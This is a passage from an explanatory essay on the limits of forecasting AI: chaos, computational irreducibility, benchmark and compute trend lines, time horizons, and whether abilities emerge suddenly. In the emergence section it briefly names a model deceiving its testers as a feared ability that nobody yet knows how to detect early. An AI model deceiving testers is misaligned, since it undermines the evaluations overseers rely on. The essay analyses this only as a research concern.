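For the first few steps the runs stay close together. By the tenth, one is near the bottom of the range and the other is near the top. Writing x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle, shows why. The next value, 4x(1 − x), equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately gains only about ten more steps of useful prediction, and measuring it a million times more accurately gains about twenty.

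Chaos limits what advanced AI could predict, as well as what people can predict about AI. The research group AI Impacts worked out the case of a pinball bouncing between disks, where the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. Nobody can measure a pinball's position more precisely than an atom's width, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict where the ball would go after the twelfth bounce.

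But the statistics of the logistic map are very predictable. For almost any starting point, the long-run average of x is one half, and x lies below one quarter on a third of the steps. We can predict this for the millionth step onwards without knowing the starting point. Similarly, scientists can say a good deal about how warm a future decade will be, although daily weather forecasts fail within a couple of weeks.

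The averages hold only as long as the rule stays the same. If the 4 in the formula becomes 3.2, x settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. Climate forecasts have the same weakness, so scientists make them conditional on how much carbon dioxide people emit. A forecast of average AI progress likewise depends on assumptions about money, chips and the way researchers work.

The argument about AI fails at step 4, because nobody has shown that AI progress is chaotic in this sense. Showing it would require comparing histories that began almost identically, and there is only one history. Training runs are easier to repeat, and the evidence from them is fairly reassuring. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights but about the same average error. AI's history may well contain some of Gell-Mann's frozen accidents, but an accident can have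 lasting effects without every small difference growing exponentially.

Even if someone proved that AI progress was chaotic, forecasters would not know much about how far ahead they could predict until they knew how fast errors grew. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to become large, so astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead.

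### Processes with no shortcut

The last argument comes from the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram and doesn't depend on measurement errors. A forecaster could know a system's rules and starting point perfectly and still be unable to predict what it will do.

1. Some processes are computationally irreducible: no calculation reaches the result much faster than running the process itself.
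2. Complex systems in nature are often of this kind.
3. So the only way to learn what such a system will do is to run it, or an equally long computation, to the end.
4. If AI is such a system, nobody can foresee its course by a shorter route.

Wolfram based this largely on cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Only 256 such rules are possible, and some produce patterns that look random. One of them, Rule 110, can carry out any calculation a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for answering some questions about its future.

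Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether such systems might become predictable if one ignored the details. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a simpler rule that would run on the shortened row. Running the original rule and then shortening the row had to give exactly the same result as shortening the row first and then running the new rule.

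Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simpler description of rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. They put the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with a single cell, coloured black only if all three were black. The shortened row obeys rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black a step earlier. Any black stretch therefore shrinks by one cell at each end per step until it vanishes, which makes the shortened row very easy to predict, but the prediction gives no information about the finer patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules, and could not tell whether they failed on the other 16 for a fundamental reason or because their computers were too slow.

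This result is striking, but people who cite it against Wolfram tend to leave out its limitations. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that anyone had proved irreducible, and the simple description that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is trivial. It predicts that a certain pattern of five cells, which can appear in the starting row, will never appear afterwards. Rule 146 has a useful coarse description, but nobody had proved that it was irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld could build an irreducible system with a less trivial description by running rules 110 and 128 side by side and ignoring rule 110, but this seems somewhat contrived.

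Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, is more encouraging. It argues that the rules governing very large blocks of cells must be simple, so the chance of finding a coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks grow. However, both papers concern systems in which every cell follows the same short rule, which is not true of companies and governments.

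Hendrycks gives a gas as an example of a system simple enough to average over, but even there physicists had to discover that temperature and pressure were the right quantities to use. *Prediction* (2010) observes that the real difficulty is finding the right level of description. A forecaster who chooses the wrong one may get a prediction that is certain but useless, like the one for rule 110.

Irreducibility also matters less for some AI systems than for others, because it rules out predicting a system by a shortcut, but not by running it. Perhaps nobody can work out a language model's answer without doing all the arithmetic, but a computer does that arithmetic in seconds, and developers can ask the model millions of questions before release. The world economy with AI in it is much harder to predict, since nobody has a faster copy to run ahead of the real one. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's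 theorem, which shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some given way. It's still possible to test a particular model, or to prove something about a particular program.

### Which forecasts the arguments leave standing

All four arguments limit how much detail anyone can predict. Nobody should expect to know a superhuman system's exact moves, the content of future discoveries, or the full state of a chaotic or irreducible system far ahead. But the arguments don't show that every average, rate or final outcome is unpredictable. The temperature of a room, for example, can be predicted even though the motion of each molecule can't. The arguments also don't show that any particular average is predictable, which requires some reason why the details cancel out or stop mattering.

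Some people who fear AI use this kind of reasoning themselves. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish hard predictions from easy ones. Nobody can say which numbers will win the lottery, but it is easy to predict that a person who buys one ticket will lose. Similarly, an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can follow its molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster from superhuman AI is also easy to predict, although they don't claim to know how it would happen.

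It is a mistake to reject this form of argument merely because its proponents can't describe the steps. But people can easily predict that a lottery ticket will lose and an ice cube will melt because they know the odds of the lottery and the physics of ice. Almost every possible arrangement of the water molecules is a melted one. Nobody has a comparable count of the ways AI could turn out, so the conclusion has to rest on separate claims about what goals AI systems will have and whether people could correct them.

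## The case that AI progress follows trends that can be extrapolated

Most people who forecast AI draw a line through past results and extend it. They claim that discoveries have been arriving at a fairly steady rate, without claiming to know what the next one will be. How well this method works depends heavily on what the line measures.

### Predicting a model's error before training it

The most precise forecasts concern a model's average prediction error. OpenAI gave the best-known example in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. Its researchers trained small models by the method they were using for GPT-4, some with 10,000 times less compute. They measured each model's error on some of the company's own code, kept out of the training data, then fitted a power law to the results and extended it to GPT-4's size. GPT-4's final error was almost exactly on the curve.

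A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose that in the small runs, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 11%. A 10,000-fold increase is four such steps, so the error should fall to 0.89<sup>4</sup>, or about 63%, of its starting value. If the large run's error strays from the line, the run probably has a bug.

But a scaling law links error to compute, not to dates. In November 2026 OpenAI published the errors of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, again measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Scaling laws could still hold through such a break if OpenAI began to use much more compute or better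 methods. But extending the 2022–2025 line into 2026 would have badly underestimated how much the error fell.

A low error also does not guarantee a capable model. A language model first learns to predict text, in pretraining, and then practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well, in reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, did much to establish scaling laws in 2020. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he still recommends using pretraining error to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. Figures from the same article show that this error does not determine how strong the model will be after reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). They are scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI),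 the scale that merges many benchmarks into one.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining error | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest pretraining error of the four but scores well below o1 and o3. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have almost the same error but score 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning can evidently add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining error. So pretraining error, which developers can predict best, is no longer a very good guide to the abilities people want to know about.

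### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmark scores are closer to what people want to know, but a single benchmark gives a poor trend line. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A straight line through those two points passes 100% in 2024, but progress slowed sharply. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% a year later. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. The trend ended because the test had no questions left that could separate good models from better ones.

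Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way round this. They gave each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, D. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which measures how quickly scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model scores 50%. When α is 2, a model scores 88% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, and close to 0% if it is two or ten units below, so a single benchmark can't distinguish between two weak models.

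Ho and colleagues then searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because some models were tested on several benchmarks, GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be placed on the same scale even if no single test is useful for both, as long as a chain of other models connects the tests they were given. The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero and its slope at one.

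The calculation uses no dates or compute figures, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise steadily over time. Yet when Ho and colleagues plotted the capability of the best models against their release dates, the points lay near a straight line that rose 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly rise is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Summarizing a model's abilities in one number hides some differences between models. Claude models do better than the number predicts on a software-repair benchmark and worse on one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. But among benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, the single number explains about 81% of the variation on average. This suggests a way to forecast a particular test in two steps: predict general capability, then use it to estimate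 the score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of this type with direct extrapolation from compute or release date, and checked both against past data.

### A forecast and its result

The ECI uses the same method with friendlier numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, so these two models seem to anchor the scale. The best score on 18 November 2025 was about 154, for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 18. The forecast for a year later is simple:

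154 + 15.5 ≈ 169

The range of slopes gives 167 to 172. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who has forecast AI progress for years, also forecast 169 for the end of that year. Extending the trend to that date gives about 171, so Cotra expected progress to slow a little.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169, exactly as forecast, until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. That left the forecast five points too low, which is about four months of progress at the forecast rate. Records rise in jumps when companies release models, so part of any miss is due to release dates. A forecast of no change would have been 20 points too low.

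Epoch AI refits the index as new scores come in, and all this would mean little if the scale had stretched in between. To check, we can compare the scores of older models: o1 has 142.3 points and o3 has 146.8 in the table with the November 2025 record, and they have 142.7 and 147.1 in a later table from about early September 2026. A drift of less than half a point can't account for a miss of five. The comparison would not catch a rescaling in the last two months before the record, but nothing suggests there was one.

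One good year is a short record, though, and earlier years were less regular. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 points in March 2022, and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later. The best score was 126.6 by mid-March 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) and 142.3 by March 2025 (o1), so the yearly gains were about 7, 1 and 16 points. A forecaster in the spring of 2024 could easily have concluded that progress was nearly over.

### How wrong a forecast should be

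Complexity scientists might seem the last people to put faith in trend lines, but some of them have worked out how far to trust one. J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who helped to develop chaos theory, and the economist François Lafond published *How predictable is technological progress?* in 2016. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

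Each year the value changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n(t) of typical size K. The forecast change over the next τ years is the average yearly change over the past m years, multiplied by τ. This forecast has two sources of error.

1. New shocks pile up. Independent shocks partly cancel, so after τ years their combined variance is K²τ.
2. The forecaster has only m years of data, so the estimate of the drift is itself a little off, with variance K²/m. Over τ years this mistake is repeated τ times, which gives a variance of K²τ²/m.

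Adding the two and taking the square root gives the typical error:

K √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term matters most at short range and the second at long range. The table gives the typical error, as a multiple of K, for forecasters with 2 or 20 years of history.

| Years ahead | 2 years of history | 20 years of history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.9 |

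For next year's forecast, a short history is nearly as good as a long one. For ten years ahead it doubles the error.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the past costs of 53 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available at earlier dates, then compared them with what happened. Once they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, the errors had about the spread that the theory predicted. The forecasts were often wrong, but planners could estimate in advance how large the errors were likely to be.

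This applies only roughly to the ECI, because there are only three yearly gains and the early scores are uncertain (GPT-3.5's 90% range runs from 104 to 122). Gains of 7, 1 and 16 points have a standard deviation of about 7.5. With three years of history, the typical error one year ahead is then 8 or 9 points, so a miss of five points is ordinary.

The plain version of Farmer and Lafond's rule would have done worse, however. It uses the average gain over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, 9.6 points a year, which gives a forecast of about 164 for November 2026, some 10 points too low. The forecast of 169 did better because Epoch AI had decided that the trend changed in April 2024 and used only the slope after that date. The random-walk formula assumes constant drift, so such a change can be represented only as a run of positive random shocks.

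### Trends that bend

The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is fairly good. Epoch AI fitted a straight line and a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that had held the record between December 2021 and December 2025. The bent line fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. It rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line still fitted better 80–90% of the time, depending on the penalty. Ho and colleagues found much the same on their own scale, where the slope nearly doubled in spring 2024.

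It is less clear that the trend bent sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the bend came between March 2023 and August 2024, and it didn't test a curve that steepens gradually. The new slope is the best guess for next year if the trend bent once, but it will be too low if the trend is steepening gradually.

The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. A trend line fitted to earlier scores could not have included the effect of this change in method.

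A change in the rate of progress causes larger errors the further ahead a forecast goes. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which was about the worst time to do so. Their forecast was still only slightly too low over the following year. But if a forecaster expects 8.3 points a year and the actual gain is 15.5, the forecast will be about 7 points too low after one year and 36 after five, which is more than two years of progress at the new rate.

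Forecasters may be able to detect a change in the trend soon after it happens. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulated histories that had no acceleration, so a forecaster who changed the trend line at every alarm would often be reacting to noise.

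The trend may have bent again since then. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the company's models have gained points on its own index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The public record on the ECI also sped up, but by less. It rose by 20 points in the year to November 2026, where the old trend implied 15.

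### Measuring progress in hours of human work

METR's time horizon expresses ability in a unit that anyone can understand. The curve that METR fits to a model's successes and failures has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If β is 1 and h is four hours, the model will succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, since 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8, and on a third of eight-hour tasks.

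From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and in METR's data the doubling time appeared to shorten to about four months from 2024. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores, which come from other benchmarks, explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This agreement is reassuring because the two measures track progress in quite different ways. They combined the two to project a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, but the 95% interval ran from under 3 weeks to 30 weeks.

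Doublings of an AI's time horizon are not all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The new fit shows that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do a three-minute task can nearly do a thirty-minute one. Going from thirty minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder. Some of the rapid growth on METR's chart may come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range. If so, that growth is a poor guide to the speed of progress in general.

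### When the tasks run out

The more pressing problem is that METR has too few long tasks. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Earlier intervals spanned a factor of about two in each direction. They widen as models solve nearly all the tasks, because the estimate then depends on a handful of hard ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the length range that mattered most for models at the time, so solving one or two more could lengthen the horizon considerably. Many of these were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which companies train their models on anyway.

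In January 2026, Cotra used the trend to forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. On the old trend, the best models should have taken more than six months to reach that horizon.

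This apparent sharp break in the trend is uncertain, because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and overlaps most of the interval for Opus 4.5. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally either. The count of tasks is more persuasive. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that its staff thought would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it.

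Cotra also doubts that the unit means much at that length. Five people can't usefully split a one-hour bug fix, but a project that takes one person a year is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might, with good enough record-keeping, be able to complete projects of any size. The charted trend would still be rising by doublings even though the ability it represents had jumped in one step. By November METR's researchers were still struggling with measurement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

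These results don't show how well models do ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between benchmark results and real work is growing. It reports that between June and October, the length of internal tasks on which OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's chart implied. The essay attributes this to benchmark tasks needing answers that a computer can mark, which leaves out most of the mess in real jobs.

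This is a strong objection to reading a time horizon of 12 hours as "can replace a person for 12 hours", and METR itself warns against that reading. It is a much weaker objection to the trends, because a forecast of benchmark scores can be accurate even if the scores exaggerate usefulness. The critics have shown that forecasting usefulness requires a second trend, for the gap between scores and usefulness, and a few months of data from one or two companies is little to extrapolate from.

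### Whether compute drives the trend

Many forecasters trust the trends because they think they know the cause. Compute has grown steadily, companies announce their data centres years ahead, and so progress should continue for at least as long as the building does. To see how much of the trend compute explains, Ho and colleagues wrote capability as

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more of it, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, and got about 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by about 0.3 a year. To reach the same capability a year later, a developer therefore needed less compute by a factor of e<sup>0.3/0.168</sup>, or about six.

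This splits the trend almost evenly between training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen report, it adds 0.168 × ln 4.5, or about 0.25 units. Algorithms add 0.3, for a total of 0.55, which matches the observed trend. The match shouldn't inspire much confidence, because k varied considerably between families of models, and the plausible range for the yearly saving in compute ran from no saving to a fiftyfold one.

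Kaplan wrote in a December 2026 article that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Anthropic's compute use have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concluded that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people had expected, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026).

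Anthropic has reasons to present its methods as efficient, and "most" allows for exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models may well have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Still, the statement should worry forecasters who start from estimates of other people's training runs. If those estimates were too high, forecasters also credited too much of the progress to compute.

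Progress might not carry on if the supply of chips stopped growing. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argue that algorithms should improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly, because researchers need compute to try out new ones. In their model the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, and under one projection of OpenAI's spending some milestones arrive years later than the plain trend implies. This is consistent with Kaplan's figures, which concern the compute used to train a released model, since a company could use far more compute on experiments than on the final run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

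The model assumes that AI can't speed up research without more compute, which many researchers dispute. But it shows a weakness in extending the ECI or time horizon trend by eye. Both trends come from years when spending on compute grew very fast, so they provide no evidence about what happens when that growth slows. This matters little for forecasts of next year, because most of the chips for next year's models are already on order or running. A forecast for 2030 is only as reliable as the forecaster's guess about how much investors will spend on compute.

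## Whether new abilities and behaviours appear without warning

A model's average error falls smoothly as developers use more compute for training. But the average covers a very wide range of tasks, and performance on one of them can improve suddenly while the average keeps falling smoothly. People who worry about catastrophe mostly care about particular tasks, such as breaking into power stations or deceiving testers. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether developers can tell beforehand that a model will gain such an ability.

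In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that scaling laws made large models a fairly safe investment, but that nobody could predict which skills a larger model would have. Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model can write, so performance on it can change quickly without changing average performance much.

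One example is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got the sum right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights got it right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion got it right 80% of the time. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. It scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion weights and 60% at 280 billion.

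Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and called an ability emergent if only larger models have it, the narrow sense that many AI researchers now use. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. Some of their cases were techniques, such as prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step, which did better than ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10<sup>23</sup> operations or more.

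### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a reply has ten tokens and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole reply is right with probability p<sup>10</sup>.

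| Accuracy per token | 10-token reply wholly right | 100-token reply wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 0.8 | 11% | about 0% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

Accuracy per token can rise steadily while the score for whole replies stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. The rise comes later and is sharper when replies are longer.

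GPT-3's addition scores fit this explanation quite well. If we treat each sum as four digits that must all be right, a score of 1% means that about 32% of the digits were right, 8% means 53%, and 80% means 95%. This calculation is rough, because errors in neighbouring digits are probably related, but it suggests that what looked like a sudden jump was a fairly gradual improvement. Quanta Magazine reported that Schaeffer's team found similarly gradual improvement when they used measures that gave credit for partly correct sums.

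Wei and colleagues had already noticed that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual progress. On six of their tasks, the model's error on the correct answer was falling even at sizes where its score had not improved. They didn't think this would let anyone predict the size at which the score would rise.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". This goes too far, because people who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong line may not run at all. Users therefore care about the chance of a wholly correct reply, and the jump in that chance is no less important to them because the calculation explains it.

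The calculation helps with forecasting, because a forecaster can extend the smooth trend in accuracy per token and then work out the success rate. But small errors in the trend become large errors in the result. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.98 per token and the true figure is 0.99, the forecast success rate for a 100-token reply is 13%, when the real one is 37%. The forecaster also has to think of the task in the first place and know roughly how many steps it takes.

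### Jumps that survive a change of metric

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so errors can't compound along the reply. Wei and colleagues' main objection to the metric explanation was that several of the jumps they reported were on tests of this kind. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a more direct check. Researchers took snapshots of models during training and tested them on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right choice, and a version of the Brier score. The last two are continuous measures, but all three improved abruptly once the model's average error had fallen below a certain level.

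*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. Researchers have since found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the error on single examples, and in a network's internal workings during one training run. So some abilities only look sudden and others are sudden, and nobody can tell which are which from test scores alone.

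Krakauer and colleagues call a property emergent only if it allows a shorter description of the system, and they don't think a jump in performance is good evidence of emergence. They point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until somebody adds the final loop. Its performance then jumps, but this doesn't show that anything has organised itself in a new way. They also distrust the comparison with freezing water, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model stands for billions of weights and a vast body of text that people wrote.

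Krakauer and colleagues think better evidence of emergence would include skills that carry over to different problems. Some abilities that researchers had called emergent later turned out to be fragile. This affects forecasting as well as terminology, because a model that adds three-digit numbers by a general method will probably manage four digits before long, while one that has memorised many sums may not. Krakauer and colleagues also concede that nobody has a theory of which tasks models will handle just by getting larger.

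### Training the same model many times

Large training runs are expensive, so most charts of ability against model size show one run for each size. Every run starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Runs with different seeds usually reach about the same average error but don't always learn the same skills.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add long numbers, using hundreds of different random seeds. The training examples had numbers of up to 35 digits and the test had 40-digit numbers, so a network could do well only by learning a method that worked beyond the lengths it was trained on. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly.

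This split can produce a sudden jump from a gradual change. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most common result switches from failure to success, although the chance of success has risen only modestly. Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs with more than 20% of answers right mostly rose gradually. In a similar task, the chart showed a steady climb with one choice of random seeds and a sudden jump with another.

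When Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, scoring each reply by the error on its worst token, the runs still formed two clusters. They also found a real threshold. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. This suggests a possible warning sign for developers, because if a few small models out of many acquire a skill, most larger ones probably will.

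To test language models without training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took a model with half a billion weights, replaced its final layers with random values and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero because they had not relearned how to answer in the required format. At 10%, some models still scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10%.

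These were small models relearning something fairly trivial, and no company will train a frontier model 80 times to see how often it learns a skill. But the skills at the edge of a frontier model's ability may be the ones most likely to depend on the random seed. If so, even the best forecaster, knowing only the model's size and data, could give only a probability that it will learn a given skill.

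Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same randomness in models trained from scratch on ordinary text. They used ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that the model had already seen. Some of the small models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier in training on average. But the skill usually appeared abruptly, at a time that varied from seed to seed.

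Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each earlier word counts when the model predicts the next one. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first snapshot that had the skill into the snapshot just before it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could, so it already had most of what the skill required apart from the right attention patterns.

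### Forecasting a particular ability

If the parts of a skill form before the skill does, a developer can watch for them. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The skill was copying, which means predicting that a repeated sequence will continue as it did before. The models acquired it between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. A simpler component, a head that attends to the previous word, always formed earlier.

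Howe's rule raised an alarm when this component passed a set strength, and forecast that copying would arrive 975 steps later, give or take 150. Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. It was right in all 10 runs with a larger network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The model's average error gave only about 50 steps of warning, and the slight improvement in copying before the jump did not help predict when the jump would come. This suggests that testing a model's behaviour may not reveal an ability while it is still forming.

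Howe also looked for cases where the rule would fail. In a language where the previous word was useful on its own, the component formed even in models that could not learn to copy, and the rule gave false alarms in all 10 runs. Requiring a second sign removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and copying. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a proportion. Copying arrives at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 means copying at about step 5,950. This version of the rule was right in all 5 new runs.

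This is the best evidence so far that warning signs can precede a sudden ability. But the networks were tiny, and Howe knew which component to watch because researchers had already worked out how transformers copy. Nobody has worked out which components a model needs to deceive its testers.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used a method that needs less knowledge of the model's internals. They gave a model an expert's worked solutions and measured how well it predicted each next token. A half-trained model may do this well even on problems it can't yet solve. From the first 80,000 steps of one model's training, they forecast its scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. Their forecasts were typically off by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5 to 6 points for forecasts based on compute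 or average error. On one benchmark, though, compute alone gave an almost perfect forecast, while their method missed by 7 points. They tried these long forecasts on only one model and on fairly easy multiple-choice tests.

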